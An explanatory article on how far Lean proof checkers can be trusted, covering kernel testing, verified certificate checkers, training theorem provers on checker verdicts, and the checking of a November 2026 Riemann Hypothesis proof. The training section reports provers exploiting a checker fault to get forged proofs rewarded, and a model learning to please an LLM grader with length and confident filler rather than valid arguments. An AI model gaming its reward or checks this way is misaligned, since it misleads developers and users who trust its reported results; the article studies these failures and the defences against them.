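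Passing every test is limited evidence that a kernel is correct, because the tests can detect only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought to include. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that correctly rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. Sonanoda is a modified copy of nanoda that, when comparing two uses of the same function, skips any arguments that are proofs. If both uses are well typed and the other arguments match, the skipped proofs must prove the same proposition. This shortcut is therefore sound as long as something has already checked the types, and the Collatz case shows what can happen when that assumption fails.

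A long list of kernels can also look more varied than it is. The results for the false recursor rule include three versions of the official kernel, a dummy program that declines everything, and both nanoda and sonanoda. Because sonanoda is a copy of nanoda, agreement between the two adds little independent evidence.

Another problem for the Arena is that nobody has written a clear specification for outside kernels. In January, the site marked nanoda as wrong because it accepted a "theorem" whose type was not a proposition. Hanson asked whether this mattered, since the difference between a definition and a theorem is mostly cosmetic to a type checker. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove `False`, but said there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". Bailey had added the missing check within half an hour.

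Copying the official kernel's behavior was a sensible way to make nanoda compatible with it, but this could also copy its faults. If the official kernel accepts something that nanoda rejects, a test based on the official kernel's result would mark nanoda as wrong. Someone would have to determine which kernel is right, and a written specification would make this much easier.

Keeping several kernels up to date also takes work. In February, each of the three complete kernels could pass every test, but they could not all do so at the same time. Breitner had moved some tests to a newer version of Lean, in which a proof had been fixed so that nanoda would accept it. Lean4lean then no longer passed every test, presumably because it didn't yet support that version. After the Collatz case, the Lean developers promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels.

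### Checkers with proofs of correctness

Testing can reveal a fault but cannot rule out others. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper on Carneiro's kernel, lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as the main ways to prevent or correct mistakes in a proof assistant. It cites Lean's own history as a warning. Carneiro had proved in 2019 that Lean's logic was sound, but Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a new rule for structures, under which a pair is equal to the pair rebuilt from its two parts, so his proof no longer directly covered the logic in use.

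Fully verifying a Lean kernel requires showing that its rules are consistent and that the program follows them. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Lean cannot prove that its full logic is consistent without further assumptions. It can still prove that the program follows the rules. Trying to prove this would have exposed the phantom-parameter fault, where the rules were right but the program skipped a check.

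Lean4lean has not yet been verified. According to the Arena, the project contains "some metatheory" of Lean as well as a working kernel. The Collatz case also shows that its treatment of inductive types had not been fully proved correct, since the missing check would have made such a proof fail. For now, lean4lean is useful as another kernel for comparison.

Checkers for SAT certificates are much easier to verify. The steps in a certificate follow a few rules of propositional logic, and the claim to prove is only that no assignment satisfies the original clauses. Verified checkers for the LRAT format therefore exist, including one that Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues verified in Coq.

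Philipp combines verification with reimplementation. For almost every certificate format in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents built two verified checkers. They first described the format in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant, and proved a simple checker correct there. Separate agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, which relies on an automatic solver called z3, so the two correctness proofs depend on different tools. Formats for fixed-width binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic have only one checker.

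These checkers are more independent of each other than lean4lean and Lean's official kernel are, but not fully. The agents that wrote the Rust versions could read the Isabelle descriptions, and one Rust parser follows an earlier parser written in Standard ML. Both checkers are written to the same specification, so an error in it would affect both. Philipp has a person and several AI agents review each specification, then freezes it so that the agents writing the checkers can't weaken it.

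Philipp found that z3, on which Verus relies, sometimes reports that a problem has no solution when it has one. Such an error could make Verus accept a faulty checker. The project therefore uses its own checkers to certify every z3 answer that Verus used when verifying them. This is circular, and it would be worthless if the only check came from the checker being verified. For most queries, though, the Isabelle checker must also certify the answer, and its proof of correctness doesn't depend on z3.

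A verified checker can still report the wrong result if its proof leaves out some of the code. The correctness proof for an early version of the LRAT checker didn't cover the code that reports the verdict. In testing, Philipp deliberately swapped the commands for reporting success and failure. The altered program still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every certificate it should have rejected. The proof now covers the choice between the two commands, but not the few lines that print the message.

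In a broader test with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack. The surrounding tools, meant to enforce rules such as the freeze on specifications, failed in six places until Philipp corrected them. In earlier sections too, the programs around a kernel often failed more easily than the kernel did.

The verified LRAT checker matches the fastest unverified one on one processor thread and beats it on eight. Much of the gain comes from checking many lemmas at once. Each lemma may cite only earlier ones, so if every separate check succeeds, the first lemma follows from the original clauses, the second from those clauses and the first lemma, and so on to the contradiction at the end. The agents proved this argument in Isabelle. If the program finds anything unusual, such as a repeated clause number, it switches to a slower check in strict order.

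### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic. He says he isn't gloating, because Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. He objects to the design, observing that only systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel" (as quoted by a reader on Hacker News).

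HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, is the usual example of the alternative. According to the same discussion, its kernel takes about 500 lines in a single file. Tools outside the kernel build data types and recursive functions from simpler definitions and prove each property they need through the kernel, so a mistake in one of these tools normally leads to a failed proof. Lean's kernel constructs auxiliary types and recursors itself, so a mistake there can produce a false theorem. In February 2025, Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's kernel had about 20,000 lines of code, but warned that he might be wrong and that the kernel's boundary isn't sharp.

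Commenters on Hacker News gave two main reasons why Lean and Rocq have larger kernels than HOL Light. Users of Lean and Rocq want to keep proofs as objects that others can check, and these objects would be enormous if they recorded every small step. Many users also want their definitions to run as programs. Both kernels can therefore evaluate recursive functions, while HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation. One commenter replied that a system can run programs without having proof objects, as Isabelle does.

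The argument about proof size seems stronger than the one about running programs. Mian and Siddique's search for powerful numbers depended on Lean's kernel doing a long calculation from a short certificate. In HOL Light, a tool would have to turn that calculation into a huge number of separate inferences. Lean's users have to trust more kernel code, but because Lean stores its proofs, they can check the kernel's results with other software.

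Lean could keep its proof objects and still make the kernel smaller. One proposal on Lean's discussion forum would move the construction of nested types out of the kernel. In place of a nested type such as `Chain`, a tool would declare an ordinary pair of types that refer to each other. The kernel would check this pair in the usual way and then replace the auxiliary type in the pair with `Tagged 5 Chain`. The author felt intuitively that this was sound and hoped it could be proved.

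The change would remove some complicated code, but the kernel would still have to check that the replacement was legitimate. That includes checking that the 5 in `Tagged 5 Chain` has the right type, even though the auxiliary type doesn't mention it. The change also wouldn't have prevented the `is_prop` fault, which was in the basic rule that separates proofs from data.

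## Using the checker's verdict to train a prover

A wrong verdict from a checker misleads anyone who relies on the proof. It does more damage when developers use the checker's verdicts to train a prover, because it then also affects the proofs the prover writes next.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), which introduced a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical set-up. In each round, the model attempts 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise.

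The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. In a simple version, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If only one attempt in 32 passes, its reward is 31/32, or about 0.97, above average. If 16 pass, each is only 0.5 above average. Training therefore gives the most weight to an attempt that passes where the others fail, even if that attempt is a forged proof.

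### How a small leak grows

Suppose that 0.5% of attempts at a set of hard problems are genuine proofs, and that another 0.2% are forged proofs that the checker accepts. The forged share of the rewarded attempts is

0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 28.6%

In a round of 8,192 attempts, that means about 41 genuine proofs and 16 forged ones. If 50% of attempts are genuine, the same leak makes the forged share of accepted proofs 0.2 / 50.2, or 0.4%. The round still contains about 16 forged proofs, but now with 4,096 genuine ones.

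Training then makes the rewarded attempts more common. Suppose it doubles the frequency of both genuine and forged proofs seven times. On the hard problems, genuine proofs rise from 0.5% to 64% of attempts, and forged ones from 0.2% to 25.6%. The developers see an acceptance rate of 89.6%, although the checker is no worse than at the start.

Real training is less regular than this. The forged share could rise, because a trick that closes any goal works on every problem, while a genuine proof helps mainly with similar problems. It could also fall if the model learns to find genuine proofs first. DeepSeek reduced the danger by training only on problems that the model could already solve sometimes. But if the checker used to identify those problems accepts forged proofs, the training set can include problems the model has never solved.

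Forged proofs can also pass from one model to another. DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-parameter prover on attempts collected while training its 671-billion-parameter prover, then put the smaller model through the same reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's hidden placeholders

DeepSeek's larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. The smaller one solved 13 that the larger one had not. DeepSeek's paper, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", attributed these 13 solutions to a technique involving `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number.

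In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion that Jiang (2025) started, Wang Jingting pointed out that both of the paper's sample proofs relied on `apply?`. This tactic searches the library for lemmas that might help and suggests them. If none finishes the goal, it fills the gap with a placeholder so that the user can keep working. Lean normally warns that a proof with this placeholder uses `sorry`.

Thomas Zhu found that in Lean versions up to 4.12.0, a failed `apply?` could suppress the `sorry` warning and any later error messages. `Cardinal.toNat` caused an error by leaving a universe level undetermined. When a proof combined the two, the file compiled without reporting an error or a `sorry` warning, but Lean never added the theorem to the environment.

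DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that version's checker relied on warning messages and the new one probably did too. That would explain why the new checker accepted missing theorems. Checking the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported the theorem as unknown.

Participants found three false proofs in DeepSeek's published material: the two samples and one of 439 solutions to miniF2F problems. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on the miniF2F solutions overnight, and SafeVerify rejected the false one because the theorem was missing. One valid proof needed about 17.8 GB of memory, so a 16 GB limit would have left it unresolved. It passed only on a larger machine.

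It is harder to tell whether training taught the model this trick. Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind because the smaller model had used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous version. But the model didn't use the trick everywhere. Leni Aniva suggested that training may have stopped before the model settled on it. Only the attempts from the training run could show how often forged proofs earned a reward.

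DeepSeek and others have since corrected the results. By June 2025, George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, had checked the larger model's 49 proofs with SafeVerify. All of them passed, but two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems, and the score fell to 47 after he corrected them. DeepSeek also withdrew the false miniF2F proof and revised its paper to acknowledge that the smaller model had exploited the fault. GasStationManager noted that the withdrawn proof had probably come from the larger model, so that model may have exploited the fault too. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that a later prover solved 86 PutnamBench problems, so DeepSeek's 47 is no longer a record.

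### Why two later audits disagree

Correcting the paper did not change the released model. In 2026, Vamshi and Yang still obtained forged proofs from DeepSeek's smaller prover. They used the checker's verdicts to guide a search, without training the prover further.

Their program works in four rounds. In each round, a model suggests four possible next steps in ordinary language, and the prover writes two complete Lean proofs for each suggestion, for a total of 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 attempts per problem. A suggestion's score is the sum of a critic model's rating, between 0 and 1, and the fraction of its proofs that compile without a visible `sorry`. The program tends to continue from high-scoring suggestions, but also tries neglected ones. If the critic rates two suggestions at 0.6 and the only proof that passes is a forgery from one of them, their scores are 1.1 and 0.6, and the search will tend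 to continue from the suggestion that produced the forgery.

After the search, Vamshi and Yang ran an axiom audit on every proof that had compiled. For DeepSeek's smaller model on PutnamBench, the results were:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" before the audit | Removed because of `sorryAx` | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
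| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

At 128 attempts, the tree search found more genuine solutions and more forged ones, and the forged share hardly changed. Each row comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang don't claim that the search caused the forgeries.

They found no forged proofs from the same model on miniF2F, where it solves over 75% of the problems. On PutnamBench, it genuinely solved less than 2% with separate attempts. The sum above predicts this pattern, although the table counts problems rather than attempts.

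Difficulty alone doesn't produce forgeries, however. On one set of physics problems, the model tried the trick on only one problem in 200, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang think it didn't know the subject well enough to write the surrounding Lean code. They also found no `sorryAx`-dependent proofs from the other two provers they tested.

The axiom audit in ProofGate seems to suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues examined 635 published proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B, and found no placeholders. All the DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs also passed a strict audit. The other 11 used native evaluation. GasStationManager had also found 11 with SafeVerify in 2025 and looked at one of them with the help of OpenAI's o3. That proof used native evaluation only to count the members of a small set.

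The two audits covered different proofs. Yang and colleagues audited published solutions to miniF2F, and Vamshi and Yang found no forgeries on that benchmark either. DeepSeek originally released 439 solutions and later withdrew the false one, so the 438 in the audit are probably the rest. Vamshi and Yang audited everything that compiled, including new attempts at much harder problems. Developers can remove a forged proof before publishing their results, but it may already have earned a reward during training.

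Auditors also need proofs to examine. Yang and colleagues report that the "released proofs" for Goedel-Prover-V2 on miniF2F were only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

### Fast and strict checks during training

In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion that GasStationManager (2025) started, Rute proposed using a fast check during training, periodically running a stricter one to find faults in the fast one, and requiring the strict check for all final results. Here, the fast check compiles the proof, compares the statement and lists the axioms. The strict check also replays every declaration from a fresh state.

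The machine time they need can be estimated from the AXLE measurements described earlier, where 1,000 requests took about 2.6 hours with the fast checker and 42 hours with `comparator`. At the fast checker's speed, checking all 8,192 attempts in one of DeepSeek's rounds would take about 21 hours of machine time, spread over many machines. The table shows the additional time for strict replay, using the acceptance rates from the earlier calculation.

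| When strict replay runs | Extra time if 0.7% pass the fast check | Extra time if 50.2% pass | Forged proofs that still earn a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on final results | None during training | None during training | All that pass the fast check |
| On a random 5% of accepted attempts | 7 minutes | 8.6 hours | About 95% of those that pass the fast check |
| On every accepted attempt | 2.4 hours | 173 hours | Only those that also pass strict replay |
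| On every attempt, without a fast check | 344 hours | 344 hours | Only those that pass strict replay |

These figures are rough because most of the AXLE requests contained failed proofs, and accepted ones may take more or less time. But they suggest that strict replay adds the least machine time on hard problems, where forged proofs matter most. Few attempts at those problems pass the fast check, so developers can replay every one that does before rewarding it. On easy problems, they can replay just a sample, since forged proofs are a small fraction of the rewards. This would be stricter than Rute's proposal and take little extra machine time.

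Checking a sample can reveal a fault but doesn't keep most forged proofs out of training. When 28.6% of rewarded attempts are forged, a random sample of ten has about a 97% chance of including at least one. When 0.4% are forged, the chance is 4%, and raising it to 95% requires a sample of about 750. After finding a forged proof, the developers have to repair the fast check and decide whether to restart from an earlier copy of the model.

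A strict check after training corrects the reported score but doesn't change what the model has learned. For example, people were still getting forged proofs from DeepSeek's smaller model the year after its release.

GasStationManager also suggested including statements known to be false in the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker must be faulty. If forged proofs pass at the earlier rate of 0.2% per attempt, 32 attempts at a single false statement have only a 6% chance of exposing the fault, while 32 attempts at each of 47 such statements have about a 95% chance. Rute warned that a model may not seriously try to prove something obviously false, so less obvious falsehoods would make better tests. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that fails the test, they may end up with one that avoids the test statements but still exploits the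 fault elsewhere.

The two also disagreed about how long such precautions would be necessary. Rute expected a small, carefully inspected checker to prevent most of these problems, barring an "ingenious exploit" such as a true kernel bug. GasStationManager thought developers should plan for occasional faults in any checker. The kernel faults that people found with AI in 2026 favor GasStationManager's view, although nobody found them by training a prover on Lean's verdicts.

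Developers also need to run the formula preflight on their training problems. According to Rute, DeepSeek's revised paper includes an example in which its model exploited contradictory assumptions in a CombiBench problem.

### Rewards from a model that grades written proofs

Many mathematical problems have no formal statement, and a kernel can't check a proof written in ordinary language, so some developers use language models as graders. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniMax's M3 model, trained partly with such a grader, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the threshold for a human gold medal. At test time, M3 also graded and repaired many candidate proofs before choosing one.

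A grader can give partial credit with scores between 0 and 1, which helps on hard problems because it can reward the better of two incomplete arguments. If 0.5% of attempts are genuine proofs, a group of 32 has only about a 15% chance of containing one. A kernel that never accepts a forged proof gives all zeros to the other 85% of groups, so the model learns nothing from them.

Its disadvantage is that a model can raise its score without improving its mathematics. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's own account of its work, compares the scores a single grader gave the earlier M2 model during training with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that got at least 0.7 in training but no more than 0.3 from the independent scorer rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

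The proofs also changed in style. Their average length nearly tripled, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Headings such as "Step 1" and sections called "Verification" became common, and the share of proofs that opened with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At difficult points, the model wrote phrases like "it can be shown" instead of giving an argument. MiniMax concluded that the model had learned to score well with the grader rather than to do better mathematics.

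For M3, MiniMax accepted more wrongful rejections in order to reduce wrongful acceptances. The new system has four stages:

1. Fixed rules give a score of zero to obviously abnormal answers, such as extremely long ones.
2. A model rewrites the remaining proofs in a standard format, so that style has less influence.
3. Three graders, set up differently and based on two models, score each proof. Some use a marking scheme, and others look for errors without one.
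4. The lowest score becomes the reward.

With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is the lowest score, 0.2, rather than the average, 0.63. This also lowers the reward for some good proofs. If each grader passed 90% of good proofs and their mistakes were independent, only 73% would pass all three. Like related kernels, though, the graders probably share some mistakes, since at least two of the three use the same model. MiniMax says the system slows training noticeably.

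*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a method that improves the grader along with the prover. In each round, DeepSeek trains a model to grade proofs, then trains a copy of it to write them. MiniMax did not adopt this method because its own models weren't yet good enough at grading. Training a grader also may not stop it from rewarding style. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), from NVIDIA and two other institutions, found that reinforcement learning improved graders' results on proofs but did not make them more precise when judging final answers. The paper concludes that current models often reward style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

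When a problem has a sound formal statement, a kernel provides a much more reliable reward. Greater length or a more confident tone doesn't help a proof pass a type check, so training can't gradually exploit such biases as it did with MiniMax's single grader. A kernel fault also has a definite cause. Developers can repair it and recheck every stored proof, whereas a new grader may just have different biases.

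A model that reads proofs can still help find faults in a checker. In May 2025, GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof to o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both noticed that the `apply?` line did not finish its goal, but they also rejected the valid proof that needed 17.8 GB of memory, because they couldn't follow its tactics. Those models are now old, but the test suggests a limited role for models that read proofs in choosing which accepted proofs a person should examine.

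## Checking the Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

In November 2026, mathematicians applied most of the steps described so far to one very large proof. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no full proof in ordinary language. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules (files that Lean compiles separately), according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

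A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematics library, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. In their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified "both the statement and the proof".

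Nobody had read the proof by then. According to RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?*, it would fill more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. The two organizations therefore relied on software. They had good reason to be careful, because four months earlier a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had passed Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard advised first checking whether the code compiled.

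### A formula that Mathlib already contained

Mathlib had contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis for years, so settling the formal statement was unusually easy, and the prover didn't write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, an account of their work on this part of the library.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. In Mathlib, this becomes:

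```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The definition covers every complex number s such that zeta is zero at s, s is not a trivial zero, and s is not 1. The last condition excludes nothing. Zeta is undefined at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, and Mathlib's version returns about −0.98 there, which isn't zero.

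The definition still depends on `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib builds through several layers of analysis. A reader doesn't have to follow them all, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the sum above wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By the identity theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties. Joseph Myers recommended this kind of check for new definitions in general.

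Another test would have been to prove that Mathlib's definition is equivalent to an earlier formal version by Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich, but Loeffler and Stoll did not attempt this.

The checking parties then had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem used this definition and not a similar one. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they used two independent comparison tools, and both found an exact match. Mathlib is the library's only direct dependency, so anyone can supply their own trusted copy of the definitions.

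### The generalized version and an indirect test

The library has five main theorems, including versions of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. A Dirichlet L-function is the zeta sum with each term multiplied by a coefficient from a repeating pattern, called a character, whose length is the modulus. The theorems cover every modulus and every Dirichlet character, but not the wider families of L-functions that have similar conjectures.

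These statements need more careful reading than the original hypothesis. Take the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which keeps only the odd terms of the zeta sum. Its L-function is

L(s) = (1 − 1/2ˢ) · ζ(s)

The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at infinitely many points with real part 0. A formal statement that put every zero except −2, −4, −6 and so on at real part 1/2 would therefore be false. A correct one has to exclude these extra zeros, for example by considering only real parts between 0 and 1. According to the Russian article *Гипотеза Римана*, the two comparison tools matched all five theorems with their stated versions, but someone still has to read those versions and judge whether they express the intended claims.

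Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who published a detailed log of his checks, also tested the statement indirectly. HeadTopics reports that he checked whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Jeffrey Lagarias found a particularly simple one in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let H(n) be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number n,

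σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) · ln H(n)

For n = 6, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.83. This inequality doesn't involve complex numbers or zeta, so a person can check its Lean version quickly. If Lean derives a statement like this from Alpöge's theorem, the theorem can't be easier than the Riemann Hypothesis. But the test doesn't protect against a kernel fault, because a forged proof of `False` would also imply the inequality.

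By early December, people had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a serious error, according to the Czech site Root.cz.

### Dozens of builds and one exported proof

The first successful builds came before the joint statement. HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* mentions several people in an online discussion, including Sutherland, who had compiled the library without errors. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a separate check on 21 November. Dozens of people eventually built the library independently and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*.

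That agreement makes some faults very unlikely, such as a corrupted download or a doctored copy of Lean on one machine. It is much weaker evidence against hostile code in the library itself. Such code would run during every build and could alter the output in the same way each time, so dozens of builds could still produce identical files.

The checking parties then exported the proof as inert data and ran the checkers on that data, which protected against hostile code in the source files. Even if such code had corrupted the export, the result would still have had to pass the kernels and match Mathlib's statement.

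Exporting doesn't protect the machines that compile the library, and nobody could read its 17 million lines first. The library came from a known mathematician at a large company, which presumably reassured many of the people who compiled it, but the procedure isn't supposed to depend on trust in the source.

### Which kernels accepted the proof

Most of the details about the replay come from Sutherland's log. He ran two outside checkers, nanoda and con-leche, on the full export. HeadTopics reports that nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds and con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds. These times are very short for a proof of this length, and HeadTopics republishes other outlets' reports, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They exclude the build, because both checkers start from exported data. Length is also a poor guide to checking time, since Mian and Siddique's certificates were short but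 slow to check.

He also ran lean4lean on all 175,187 modules. Five reached a limit on computation steps, so the right verdict for them was "unresolved" until he raised the limit and they passed.

Checking one module separately is incomplete because the checker assumes that the module's imports are correct. But if every module passes and no module imports itself through a chain of others, the separate results together show that all the modules are correct. The same reasoning applies when Philipp's LRAT checker checks many lemmas at once. Someone still has to check Mathlib separately.

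The axiom audit found that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. This agrees with Alpöge's claim, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he and Claude had formalized the arguments "without assumptions".

The joint statement names another checker, con-ron. According to Mint, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, which answers worries about a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. This protects better than another untested kernel would, but because of Gödel's theorem, the guarantee must either rest on an assumption beyond Lean's own logic or cover only whether the program follows Lean's rules. Mathematicians would probably accept a reasonable assumption, but they should know what it is.

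Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This is nearly right, but the checkers could share a bug, because parts of lean4lean are copied from the official kernel and nanoda has shared at least one of that kernel's faults. No kernel would detect a mistake in the formal statement, so comparing it with Mathlib matters as much as the number of checkers.

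### Two runs that hadn't finished

The organizations declared full confidence before all the checking was finished. According to *Гипотеза Римана*, as of 22 November Sutherland had not finished replaying the full export with Lean's official kernel or running an end-to-end check.

This seems to conflict with unwire.hk's report that all the modules had passed replay in Lean's kernel. The most likely explanation is that the two articles describe different runs. The official kernel can replay the compiled modules one at a time, starting each from its imports, or replay the whole export from an empty environment. The module-by-module replay would have finished, but not the full replay. The joint statement also lists the official kernel among the checkers used, perhaps because of the module-by-module replay or because someone else had completed the full one.

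The table sets what people did beside the steps of the procedure.

| Step | What the checking parties did | State on 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the formula | Used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann Hypothesis | Finished |
| Build the submission | Compiled all 175,187 modules, dozens of times | Finished |
| Read the certificate as data | Exported the proof and ran checkers on the export | Finished |
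| Replay from a fresh state | Ran nanoda and con-leche on the full export | Finished |
| | Ran the official kernel on the full export | Still running |
| Replay module by module | Ran the official kernel and lean4lean | Finished, with a higher limit for five modules in lean4lean |
| Compare the statements | Ran two tools on the five main theorems | Finished |
| Audit the axioms | Listed the axioms of the five main theorems | Finished |
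| Run the steps together | Started an end-to-end check | Still running |

The missing replay was a modest gap. The official kernel had already checked every ordinary declaration once, during the builds. That check ran in the same process as the library's own code, which could in principle have interfered with it. Finishing the replay would have removed this doubt, but nanoda and con-leche had already done so by accepting the export outside that process.

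When people carry out the steps separately, they can make mistakes in between, such as comparing the statement in one file but replaying a different file. The end-to-end check avoids this by going from the source files to a verdict in a single run. Identical exports from dozens of builders made such a mix-up unlikely, though they didn't exclude it.

This evidence gave the two organizations good grounds for confidence on 21 November. It would have been useful for news reports to mention more often that two runs were unresolved, particularly since the proof's size was the probable cause. Both runs would have taken minutes on an ordinary proof.

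### From 17 million lines to 76,000

In his note, Alpöge predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter. According to Root.cz, the shorter version keeps the five main theorems and has passed independent checks.

The short version has 794 modules and averages about 96 lines per module, compared with 99 lines per module in the original. It is shorter almost entirely because it has fewer modules. The library builds in under half an hour.

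The proof is also small enough for `comparator` to check. The run took about five hours, 20 times the longest time limit AXLE allows, so a team that relied on AXLE would have received a timeout for a valid proof.

Six programs checked the short version. One team could use `comparator`'s sandbox but a second team could not, so the second team's result is weaker evidence by itself. It is still useful as a repetition of the first team's check on another machine.

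The Anthropic team also released a more readable version, of about 300,000 lines. A check of that version ran out of memory, so the correct verdict is again "unresolved". The failure has no bearing on the short version, which is a separate certificate for the same theorems.

The new certificate also makes the unfinished runs on the original less important, because a theorem needs only one valid proof. Anyone satisfied with the checks of the new certificate's 76,000 lines can accept the Riemann Hypothesis without waiting for the official kernel to finish the original's 17 million. However, the two proofs don't count as independent discoveries, because they have the same source and the second is a shortened form of the first.

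Shortening the proof also makes a hidden kernel exploit less plausible. Such an exploit can be very small, as in the Collatz case, and would be hard to spot in one lemma among 175,187 modules. With 794 modules, people who follow the mathematics have a realistic chance of noticing a lemma that doesn't follow from the ones before it.

On 29 November, Axiom Math, the company behind AXLE, announced an extension to further zeta functions, those of totally real and CM fields, which are two families of number systems. An independent check published the next day confirmed that the code builds and that it uses three axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, as Axiom Math had disclosed. These external axioms represent theorems from the mathematical literature that are assumed without proof in the Lean code. According to Root.cz, somebody must still compare each axiom with the published theorem, because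 an axiom that is even slightly stronger could invalidate the whole extension. An axiom audit under the strict rule used for the original proof would reject the extension, but a checking party that permits the three axioms by name can accept it as a conditional result.

### Readers and the Clay Institute

None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the proof before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to HeadTopics, he acknowledged that it uses methods from outside his field that he doesn't fully understand.

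Explanations began to appear within days. Rubinstein published a 15-step account of the basic argument, which connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024 in absolute value. If another argument shows that it is smaller, one of the assumptions is false. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, and this conflict gives the bound it needs on the primes.

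There are two longer expositions, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems did much of the work on both, and by about 1 December nobody independent had reviewed either in full. Their arguments may differ from the Lean proof in places, as some arguments in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did.

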